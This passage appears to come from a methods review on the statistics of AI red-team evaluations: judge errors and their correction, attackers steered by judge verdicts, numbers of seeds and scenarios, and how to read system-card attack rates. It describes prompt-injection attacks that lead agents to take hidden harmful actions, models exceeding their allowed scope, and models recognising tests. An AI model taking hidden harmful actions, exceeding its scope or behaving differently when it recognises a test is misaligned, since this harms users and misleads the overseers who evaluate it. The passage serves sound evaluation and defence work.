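MT-Bench is not a red-team test, but Messing found a similar pattern in safety ratings of 141 replies. Differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. Interactions of judges with individual replies added 16.7%, and interactions with the wording of the judge's instructions added 12.4%. Random variation between reruns contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times as many calls. Five wordings and eight repeats with the same three judges would take 120 times as many calls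 and gain only another 5%. (The judge's share was smaller in the studies by Gautam and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, which also varied the attacker.)

Rotating judges works for averages, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular attack succeeded, because only one judge scores each transcript. It also can't remove a mistake that the whole panel makes.

### Mistakes that judges share

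Shared mistakes seem to be common on adversarial outputs. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that four targets gave under five attack methods. An automated judge had flagged every one of these replies as harmful, but the human labellers agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

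The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection of replies, half harmful and half harmless, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy was as low as 51% for one judge and 59% for another. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

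These figures probably understate how well judges do across all the replies in a red-team run. The human labellers saw only replies that a judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right. The study shows that a second judge can hardly tell which of the first judge's flags are correct, but it can't measure how many real successes the first judge missed.

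Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, the 59% judge's accuracy fell to 30% and the 51% judge's fell to 23%. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed the same. For some harmful requests, almost all the judges agreed and were still wrong. A tester therefore needs some human labels, or a program that can check directly whether the harm occurred.

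### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The reported rate is then

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

That is more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the flags are false alarms. Even a target that resisted every attack would have a reported success rate of 5%. With this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above 33%, because missed successes then outnumber false alarms.

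Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. With R for the reported rate, c for the share of real successes that the judge catches and f for the share of failures that it wrongly flags,

corrected rate = (R − f)/(c − f)

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. Schwinn and colleagues instead multiply the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct. That would give 1.8%, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed.

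The tester has to estimate c and f from transcripts with human labels, which adds uncertainty. If a is the corrected rate, n the number of attempts, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of labelled successes and failures, then

standard error = √[R(1 − R)/n + a²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (c − f)

With 1,000 independent attempts and 100 labelled transcripts each of successes and failures, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the 2% success rate being estimated. Unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 2.5 points. Labelling 2,000 failures instead of 100 would reduce it to 1.1 points, because at low success rates nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false-alarm rate.

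*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to testing whether the true rate is below a limit. If that limit is 5%, the equivalent limit for the reported rate is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 9.25%. The method then lowers this limit to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the judge. With 1,000 attempts and 100 labels of each kind, a target would pass at the usual 5% risk of error only if its reported rate were below about 5.5%. The target in the example, at 6.7%, would fail, but it would pass with 2,000 labelled failures, which would raise the cutoff to about 7.5%.

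### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge flags real successes more often than failures, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If c is only slightly larger than f, dividing by c − f magnifies every error. For a judge that is right 55% of the time on a balanced set, c − f is 0.10, so the correction multiplies errors by ten. With the judges Schwinn and colleagues tested, the correction would be useless on replies of that kind.

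A judge's error rates can also change from one target to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on exam questions with known answers. In biology, the difference between one judge's two rates was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Fiedler shows that correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the worse model look better, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for each model and how much it changes between models.

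That check can miss differences in the judge's error rates between targets, so testers should compare c and f separately. In the earlier example of two equally vulnerable targets with reported rates of 60% and 46%, the difference between c and f is 0.60 for both. But applying the first target's error rates to the second target's 46% gives a corrected rate of 27%, when the true rate is 50%.

A report of zero successes needs particular care because the judge may have missed some. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in customer-service conversations, and points out that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. If a judge catches 20% of successful attacks and flags none of 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 15%.

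### When the judge also steers the attacker

The judge's errors can affect the attacks as well as the score, because in some systems, including CART, the judge's verdicts influence what the attacker tries next. *ATTCK-R* (2026) describes an attacker that plans each turn from such verdicts, and notes that one wrong verdict in the middle of a conversation can redirect everything after it. The attacker may build on a failing approach after a false alarm, or abandon a working one after a missed success. Rescoring the saved transcripts with a better judge corrects the count, but it can't show which attacks the attacker would have made if the original verdicts had been right.

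An attacker that searches for high scores also collects the judge's mistakes. Suppose it tries 1,000 texts against the target in the earlier example, and 2% of them really work. The judge flags 18 real successes and 49 failures, and the attacker keeps those 67. If the judge gives the same verdicts when it rescores the same replies, the reported success rate is 100%, while the true rate is 27%. The correction formula doesn't help, because the false-alarm rate is 5% for ordinary failures but 100% for the failures the attacker kept.

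Schwinn and colleagues found signs of this in real attacks. On one target, the method that samples many replies and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful had the highest reported success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms. JailJudge's worst result, the 48%, came from an attack that uses a judge's score to guide its search. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the searches progressed, but the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so some of the searches may have achieved little.

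A tester could measure the effect of steering by running the same attacker with two different steering judges and having people score both sets of transcripts without knowing which judge steered each set. *ATTCK-R* leaves that experiment to future work. Until someone runs it, testers should use a separate judge for the final score and estimate that judge's error rates from human labels on the attacks the search kept.

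## How many runs a stable verdict needs

Correcting the judge's errors does not remove variation from the attacker, the target and the choice of scenarios. More runs can reduce that variation, but by how much depends on what changes between runs.

The target in the invented pilot has a true success rate of 20%. In this example, the tester fails any target whose observed rate is above 30%. In the first design, the tester runs 50 scenarios once each with one phrasing and one attacker seed, for 50 attacks. The other two designs use 500 attacks each. In the second, the tester runs every scenario ten times with the same phrasing and seed. In the third, the tester draws ten seeds, gives each its own phrasing, and uses each pair once on all 50 scenarios. The table shows a D study of the three designs.

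| Source | Component | One seed, one run | One seed, ten runs | Ten seeds, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.040 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |
| Phrasing | 0.004 | 0.00400 | 0.00400 | 0.00040 |
| Attacker seed | 0.006 | 0.00600 | 0.00600 | 0.00060 |
| Scenario by seed | 0.020 | 0.00040 | 0.00040 | 0.00004 |
| Scenario by phrasing | 0.010 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.00002 |
| Residual | 0.080 | 0.00160 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 |
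| Total error variance | | 0.01300 | 0.01156 | 0.00202 |
| Standard error | | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.045 |
| Chance of a wrong "fail" | | 19% | 18% | 1% |

Ten runs per scenario reduce only the residual, which was a small part of the error to begin with. The tester pays for 450 more attacks and lowers the chance of wrongly failing the target by about one percentage point. Ten seeds with ten phrasings cost the same and nearly eliminate the mistake. (The percentages assume that the observed rate follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true.)

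Pairing seeds with phrasings is better here than crossing them. Crossing five seeds with two phrasings would also use 500 attacks, but the standard error would be 0.066 because the average would cover only two phrasings. Crossing is necessary in a pilot to separate the two effects, but the main evaluation only has to average over them.

If the attacker starts fresh in each scenario and new phrasings are easy to produce, the tester can use a new seed and a new phrasing for every conversation. Ten such conversations on each of the 50 scenarios would give a standard error of 0.032. The tester can't do this if the attacker needs a separate training run for each seed.

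These predictions depend on how accurately the pilot estimated the components. If the seed component were at the upper limit of the pilot's estimate, 0.064, the ten-seed design would have a standard error of 0.088 and a 13% chance of a wrong "fail". With one seed, the chance would be 35%.

### Verdicts near the limit

In 1977, Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a version of the absolute coefficient for decisions at a cut-off. If λ is the limit and μ is the average success rate across targets, it is

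Φ(λ) = [σ²(t) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(t) + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance]

If the average across targets is 20% and the variance between them is 0.010, as before, then with a limit of 30% the coefficient is 0.61 for the first design, 0.63 for ten runs with one seed, and 0.91 for ten seeds. With a limit of 20%, equal to the average, these fall to 0.43, 0.46 and 0.83, because decisions are harder when many targets are close to the limit.

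The coefficient describes a whole group of targets, so it can be high even when the verdict on one borderline target is unreliable. The reliability of a single target's verdict depends on how many standard errors separate its true rate from the limit. With ten seeds and a limit of 30%, the chance of a wrong "fail" is 1% at a true rate of 20%, 13% at 25% and 33% at 28%.

To keep that chance at 5%, the standard error can be at most the distance divided by 1.645. If the distance halves, the error variance must fall to a quarter. The next table gives one workable design for each distance, using the same components. The tester doesn't have to run every pair of seed and phrasing on every scenario, as long as they spread the pairs evenly.

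| Distance from the limit | Largest standard error | Scenarios | Seed and phrasing pairs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.1 points | 50 | 5 | 150 |
| 5 points | 3.0 points | 100 | 30 | 600 |
| 2 points | 1.2 points | 600 | 200 | 3,600 |

More attacks on the original 50 scenarios could never settle the last case, because the choice of scenarios alone would leave a standard error of 2.8 points. Bringing that below 1.2 takes at least 271 scenarios. The tester also needs at least 68 pairs of seed and phrasing, however many scenarios there are. If the tester can't meet both minimums, it is more honest to report that the evaluation doesn't show which side of the limit the target is on.

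The rule "fail if the observed rate is above 30%" also passes a target with a true rate slightly above the limit almost half the time. A tester who worries more about wrong passes can require the observed rate to be 1.645 standard errors below the limit, but then good targets fail more often when the evaluation is imprecise. The target with a true rate of 20% would pass only 22% of the time under the first design and 24% with ten runs per scenario, but 72% with ten seeds. A developer who expects to pass therefore has a reason to pay for more seeds.

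### When no attack succeeds

If n independent attacks all fail, the results show no spread, but the true success rate could still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately 3/n. For 500 attacks, the bound is 0.6%. A single success in 500 would raise it to about 0.95%, which is still below a limit of 1%.

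Ten attacks on each of 50 scenarios provide less information than 500 independent attacks when results within a scenario are correlated. The standard correction divides the number of attacks by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample is about 91. If no attack succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate then rises from 0.6% to about 3.3%.

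This figure is approximate. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the design effect is a correction for variance, and that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula gives only a rough guide. Kaur prefers to model the scenarios' success chances with a beta distribution, as SABER does, which gives a bound of about 2.0% here.

The tester can't estimate the intraclass correlation from the clean result, because all 500 outcomes are the same. They have to take a value from a similar evaluation or assume the worst case of 1, in which repeats add no information and the bound for 50 scenarios is 5.8%.

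The bound is higher still when probes share an attacker. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred probes, because each probe depends on the last. A second trial must start from scratch with a different seed or operator. If attackers trained under ten different seeds all fail, up to 26% of seeds could still produce one that succeeds.

Detecting rare failures takes very large samples. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 independent prompts will find no failures 59% of the time, and Kaur calculates that reducing this to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. The required number also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the attack success rate is 1% or 0.5%. The regulator would need 915 independent prompts without a failure to justify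 release. If the two candidate rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator would need about 92,000.

A clean result is also weak evidence if the attacker rarely succeeds against anything. Kaur compares the chance of success against an unsafe target with the chance against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of nine. If a fixed set of prompts is used instead, and they succeed 0.1% of the time against the unsafe target and 0.05% against the acceptable one, the same reduction takes about 4,400 clean results. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one in the 90% and 10% case. Testers should therefore also run the attacker against a model with a known weakness and report how often it succeeds there.

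### More scenarios or more runs

With n scenarios and T runs of each, and fresh seeds and phrasings throughout, the variance of the average success rate is

variance between scenarios / n + variance within scenarios / (nT)

When the total number of attacks, nT, is fixed, only the first term depends on how the tester divides them between scenarios and runs, so using more scenarios with fewer runs each never increases the standard error. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts and five times as much variance between tasks as within them. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with 10 tasks run 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower it by almost half compared with the 100-task design.

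This assumes that new scenarios are free, as they are for a Petri user who hasn't yet used all of the supplied ones. Otherwise, someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, include that cost. If a scenario costs C and each run costs c, a budget B buys B/(C + Tc) scenarios, and the variance is smallest when

T = √[(variance within / variance between) × (C / c)]

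In the invented example, when every conversation has its own seed and phrasing, the variance within scenarios is 0.120, three times the variance between scenarios. If a scenario costs $20 and a conversation costs $1, the best number of runs per scenario is √(3 × 20), or about 8. With $1,400, the tester can run 50 scenarios eight times each, for a standard error of 3.3 points. The standard error would be 4.9 points with 66 scenarios run once each, and 4.3 points with 23 scenarios run 40 times each.

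Repetition can also reduce variance only so far. Infinitely many runs would remove the variance within scenarios but leave the variance between them, so the total can fall by a factor of at most 1 + within/between, the reciprocal of the intraclass correlation. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured this factor with 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. The median model's factor was 1.34, so unlimited repetition could narrow its confidence interval by only 14%, and the most it could narrow any model's interval was 23%. On average, the models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, which left little variation for repetition to average out.

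Repetition may be able to narrow the interval more in red teaming than in these coding problems, which were run at a temperature of 0.3, because agents can be less consistent. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps, Mustahsan and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search. At that correlation, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 45%. For GPT-5 on the same level, the correlation was 0.63, and unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by 21%. In the invented example, the limit is 50% if each run has a new seed and phrasing, but only 6% if all runs share the same seed and phrasing.

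Estimating the two components still requires a few repeats, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. In their simulations, 95% intervals that treated all runs as independent contained the true average for problems of that kind only 60% to 72% of the time.

### Comparing two targets

Repeating each scenario is more valuable for judging whether one target is safer than another. If both targets face the same scenarios, much of the variance between scenarios cancels out, so run-to-run variation makes up a larger share of what remains.

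Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models on ordinary benchmarks. With one answer per question, paired comparisons, which compare models question by question, typically had about half the variance of comparisons on separate sets of questions. Most of the remaining noise usually came from randomness in the models' answers, which averaging can reduce. In Wang's example, where models solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

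Averaging helps most when the models being compared are similar, such as two versions of the same target. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software bugs. The standard error due to the choice of bugs was about a sixth of the standard error due to randomness in the answers. The paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per bug, too small to be convincing, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints.

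In red teaming, the two targets should also share their phrasings and seeds. If the targets have half of the main-effect variance in common, as before, ten seed and phrasing pairs on 50 scenarios give a standard error of 4.7 points for the difference, compared with 6.4 when the tester draws everything separately for each target. A difference of about 9.5 points would be clear, whereas the design with one seed and one phrasing needed a difference of 24 points.

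The simplest analysis is to compute the difference between the two success rates for each seed and phrasing pair, then take the mean and standard error of those ten differences. The standard error reflects variation across seeds and phrasings but treats the scenarios as fixed. With only one run per scenario, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the two versions' results differ. If the attack works only on the old version in 12 scenarios and only on the new version in 4, the test statistic is (|12 − 4| − 1)²/16, or about 3.1. This is below the 5% threshold of 3.84, so a 12-to-4 split would not be enough to call the new version safer.

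When failures are rare, even a large improvement is hard to detect. Kaur estimates that an unpaired comparison needs about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the same comparison has a 23% chance.

### Stopping early

Many testers watch the success rate as results come in and stop once it looks stable. But any running average flattens as results accumulate, as it did in the CART runs. If every attack uses the same seed, the average will settle on the rate for that seed.

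Stopping as soon as a result is statistically significant is also misleading. A tester who compares two equally safe targets at ten evenly spaced points during testing, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will wrongly report a difference about 19% of the time. If the tester keeps adding runs and checking without limit, a false positive is certain eventually.

A sequential test allows the tester to check the results after every attack. The simplest kind uses an imaginary gambler, like the one Li and colleagues used for undiscovered failures. Suppose the tester wants to show that the success rate is below 30%, and the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the rate is 20%. Each failed attack multiplies the gambler's money by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If the true rate is 30% or more, the gambler can't expect to make a profit,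 and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore pass the target as soon as the money reaches $20.

The betting test takes 23 attacks to reach a verdict if they all fail, and about 116 on average if the true success rate is 20%. A test of fixed size would need about 160 attacks for a 90% chance of the same verdict. But if the true rate is 25%, the betting test may never finish, because its bets roughly break even. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe versions that adjust the bet using earlier results, so they depend less on a good first guess.

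An alternative is to calculate a confidence interval that remains valid at every sample size, and to stop once all of it is on one side of the limit. The interval in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) extends 7.7 points on either side after 500 independent attempts. An ordinary interval for a 20% success rate extends 3.5 points. (The published formula narrows slightly too fast to hold over an unlimited number of attempts, though this should matter little over a few thousand.)

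Both methods account only for randomness that is drawn anew for each attack. If several attacks share a seed or phrasing, the tester should count them as one observation.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues address a harder case, in which the tester keeps choosing new inputs where the system seems weak. Because an average over such inputs doesn't measure typical performance, they test whether accuracy falls below a threshold in any group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. In simulations with a planted weakness, a tester who already knew where the weakness was could fail the system after 15 to 25 observations.

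Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that, until the tester has used up a search budget fixed in advance, no valid test can give useful evidence that the search will keep finding nothing. Even then, the pass applies only to that particular search. In their simulations, testers who sampled evenly across known groups often passed systems that had a planted weakness.

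### Published rules of thumb

Several papers recommend how many seeds or runs to use. None derives its number from an acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, and little evidence supports the numbers.

Monteuuis and colleagues advise averaging over at least three attacker seeds. Each of their success rates came from only ten prompts, so one changed result moved a rate by 10 points. The largest spread between seeds was 50 points. If each prompt were a coin flip, chance alone would give an average spread of about 37 points between the best and worst of five seeds, so the data can't show how much of the spread comes from real differences between seeds, or how many seeds are enough.

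In the invented example, using three seed and phrasing pairs would reduce the chance of a wrong "fail" from 19% to about 8%. But a tester who had to estimate the uncertainty from the three pairs' averages would get a 95% interval of roughly 25 points on either side. With ten pairs, it would be about 8 points.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the average number of findings in their Go-Explore experiment settles after three or four seeds. For the detailed version of the search, the running average went from 16 to 8, 5.7, 5.3 and 4.6 as they added seeds. If they had added the same seeds in reverse order, it would have gone from 2 to 3, 2.3, 1.8 and 4.6. A tester who stopped after four seeds in that order would have reported an average of 1.8, less than half the five-seed average. The 95% interval for the mean of all five seeds extends from zero to about 13 findings. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge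 that they used a single order and no intervals, and they advise others to check stability in their own setup.

To estimate the intraclass correlation, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. A tester who wants a precise success rate should usually spend the same money on more scenarios rather than more trials of each.

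The most specific claim comes from Gautam and colleagues, who concluded that ten runs are enough for SimpleAudit scores to be stable to within about one point. They compared the average of all ten runs with the averages of smaller subsets of those runs. For ordinary targets, the gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine.

The problem is that the reference contains the subsets. If the ten runs have a mean of m and the tester leaves out one run with a score of x, the mean of the other nine is (10m − x)/9. It differs from m by (m − x)/9, exactly a ninth of the distance between the omitted run and the mean. The average gap must therefore shrink ninefold between one run and nine, however noisy the runs are. The reported fall is a factor of 9.2, which matches after rounding. (If they had drawn runs with replacement, the gap would have shrunk only about threefold, to 2.8 points.)

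A better measure of stability is how much the ten-run mean would change if someone repeated all ten runs. An average gap of 8.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The standard error of the ten-run mean is then 11/√10, or about 3.5 points.

According to the paper's appendix, the gaps are for individual scenarios, so 3.5 points isn't necessarily the standard error for a whole set. But another experiment by Gautam and colleagues suggests a similar figure. Four Qwen targets had standard deviations of 9 to 12 points between runs on the whole set of Norwegian safety scenarios, which gives a standard error of about 3 to 4 points for ten runs. On a larger set of 36 scenarios, the standard deviations were at most 5 points and the standard errors at most 1.6.

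Ten runs can therefore be enough for one comparison and too few for another. On the 36 scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter Borealis model scored 6.0 points higher than the Gemma 3 model of the same size. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. On the eight safety scenarios alone, Borealis led by 5.0 points. If runs varied there by about 10 points, as they did for the Qwen targets, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the lead could easily be due to chance.

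Gautam and colleagues' stability check for Petri has the same flaw. For "concerning behaviour", the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.04 points on the ten-point scale for ordinary targets, and from 0.62 to 0.07 for targets without refusals, again about ninefold. The smallest drop they report for any dimension was only about fourfold. Simple subsets of the same ten runs can't produce a drop that small, so they may have calculated that figure differently.

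## What published evaluations report, and how to read them

Most people who have to decide whether to believe a red-team result see only a few percentages, often in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. They can't rerun the attacks, but they can sometimes work out from the percentages how many scenarios were used and how much the results could change if the evaluation were repeated.

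### Working back from the percentages

VentureBeat summarised the prompt-injection results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and could reason at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

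Separate figures are more useful than a single average. A reader worried about a persistent attacker can use the figures for 200 attempts, and one who runs only coding agents can ignore the results for the graphical interface.

If the percentages for 200 attempts are the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, they also suggest how many scenarios were tested. Each share must be a whole number of scenarios divided by the total. The smallest total that gives both percentages is 14, in which case attacks would have succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them. Among totals below 100, only multiples of 14 can give a share that rounds to 78.6%.

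If there were 14 scenarios, the safeguards changed the outcome in about three. Suppose they stopped the attacker in those three and made no other scenario worse. If the safeguards had no effect, a split at least that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time, so the result at 200 attempts is weak evidence that they work against a persistent attacker. With 28 scenarios and a split of six to none, that probability would be only 3%. Readers therefore need the number of scenarios as well as the two percentages.

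If the scenarios represent a wider population, the 95% interval for 11 out of 14 scenarios is 52% to 92%. Many more attempts on the same 14 scenarios would hardly narrow it.

The single-attempt rate helps show how much the scenarios differ. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of being broken on each attempt, an attacker would break more than 99% of them within 30 attempts, but the rate after 200 attempts is only 78.6%. A beta distribution that matches both rates has α of about 0.29 and β of about 1.35, which implies an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.4. With 14 scenarios, the standard error of the 17.8% would be about 6 percentage points, however many attempts the attacker made at each. This calculation assumes independent attempts, so if the attacker learned from its failures, the scenarios probably differ even more than 0.4 suggests.

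The same approach works for a comparison OpenAI published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The test, which involves no attacker, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its allowed scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If each case produced one result, a figure that rounds to 48% requires at least 21 cases. With 21 cases for each model, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the improvement is convincing even at the smallest possible sample size.

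The 0% is less informative on its own, because no failures in 21 independent cases would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13%. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that observing no failures in the alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Readers can also check whether two reported figures are consistent. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and "near-zero" for 100 attempts on a benchmark with 19 scenarios. If attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts should succeed in between 4.5% and 9.5% of scenarios on average. The figure is 9.5% if every scenario has the same risk, and about 4.5% if all the risk is in one scenario, which would then have a 1.9% chance per attempt. So either "near-zero"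 means a rate of several per cent, or the benchmark counts attempts in some other way.

Figures from different dates may not be comparable if the judge changed between them. According to *Gray Swan*, a page about the company that ran these tests, the company and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in the benchmark, and the published figures use the corrected grades. If another developer calculated its rates before the correction, part of any difference from these figures may come from the grading. *Gray Swan* also reports that the coding tests used an adaptive attacker called Shade, limited to 200 attempts. These details help a reader decide whether a different attack budget explains a difference between two reports.

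### Which system the attacker faced

An attack success rate depends on the system's safeguards as well as its underlying model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, so an attack success rate from one can't stand in for the other in those areas.

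Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes this distinction for its tests of how the model behaves as an agent. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results help show what the model itself will do but probably overstate the risk to customers who use it with those safeguards.

Even a model's name and set of safeguards may not be enough to identify what was tested, because developers change models during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several configurations built from the same model checkpoint. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on October 26 and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. An early variant with the separate biological filters disabled rarely refused requests to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated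 variant that refused every request on the task. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.

The early and later results describe different configurations. A reader who saw only the early result would think that the model almost never refuses such requests, and one who saw only the later result would think that it always does. SecureBio's dates and descriptions let readers tell the two configurations apart. They also show that the developer had learned about this particular task before the later result, so that result is weaker evidence about similar tasks that nobody had reported.

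Readers also need to know which results led to the verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess whether a model had reached a given capability level from "additional informational assessments". This separation makes it harder to emphasize favorable results afterwards.

The card or report should also give the score that would have changed the decision, because without it nobody can calculate the chance that the decision was wrong. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its higher biological-risk threshold, but objects that readers can't tell what score would have reached it.

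Some verdicts rest on a series of claims rather than a single rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusions about misalignment on claims about models' hidden abilities, known problems, training and safeguards. Repeated audits could make one of those claims more precise, but they could not give a confidence interval for the whole argument. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

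### Percentages from automated audits

Published evaluations now also measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the activity connects awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

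The stated cut-off shows what the percentage counts, but readers also need the number of transcripts to judge the differences. If the transcripts were independent, the seven-point difference between 43% and 36% would be statistically significant with about 370 transcripts per model, while the one-point difference between 36% and 35% would require about 17,600. Both comparisons need more transcripts if several share a scenario.

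cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The effect could be large. Suppose 2% of all transcripts contain misconduct and none of these are among the 43% in which awareness shaped a choice. If the model would otherwise have behaved in those transcripts as it did in the rest, the rate of misconduct would be 2/0.57, or 3.5%. But the two groups of transcripts may differ in other ways. Scenarios that look artificial may also contain stronger temptations, in which case the calculation would give the wrong answer. Only a test that changes the model's awareness while holding the scenario fixed could settle this.

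Similarly, a phrase such as "within the margin of error" is useful only if the reader knows what the margin covers. Anthropic uses the phrase for a small drop in Opus 5.5's election-integrity results. A margin that covers only repeated answers to the same questions is narrower than one that also covers the choice of questions. NIST makes this distinction when it separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

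### A competition with 464 human attackers

Human attackers are a useful comparison for automated ones because they can invent approaches that no attacker model was told to try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest collections of human attacks, from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several developers and government institutes. In the competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

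The participants attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Each scenario began with an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and gave the attacker control of one piece of outside text. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, if its final reply also showed no sign of that action. Programs checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and a model judged the reply in 34 of them. The success rates therefore mostly measure hidden harm, and the agents may have taken the harmful action more often than those rates indicate.

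The success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, which is better for estimating how often a try works because participants could hold back obvious failures. The 3.2% figure may still be somewhat low, since participants might not have submitted every success.

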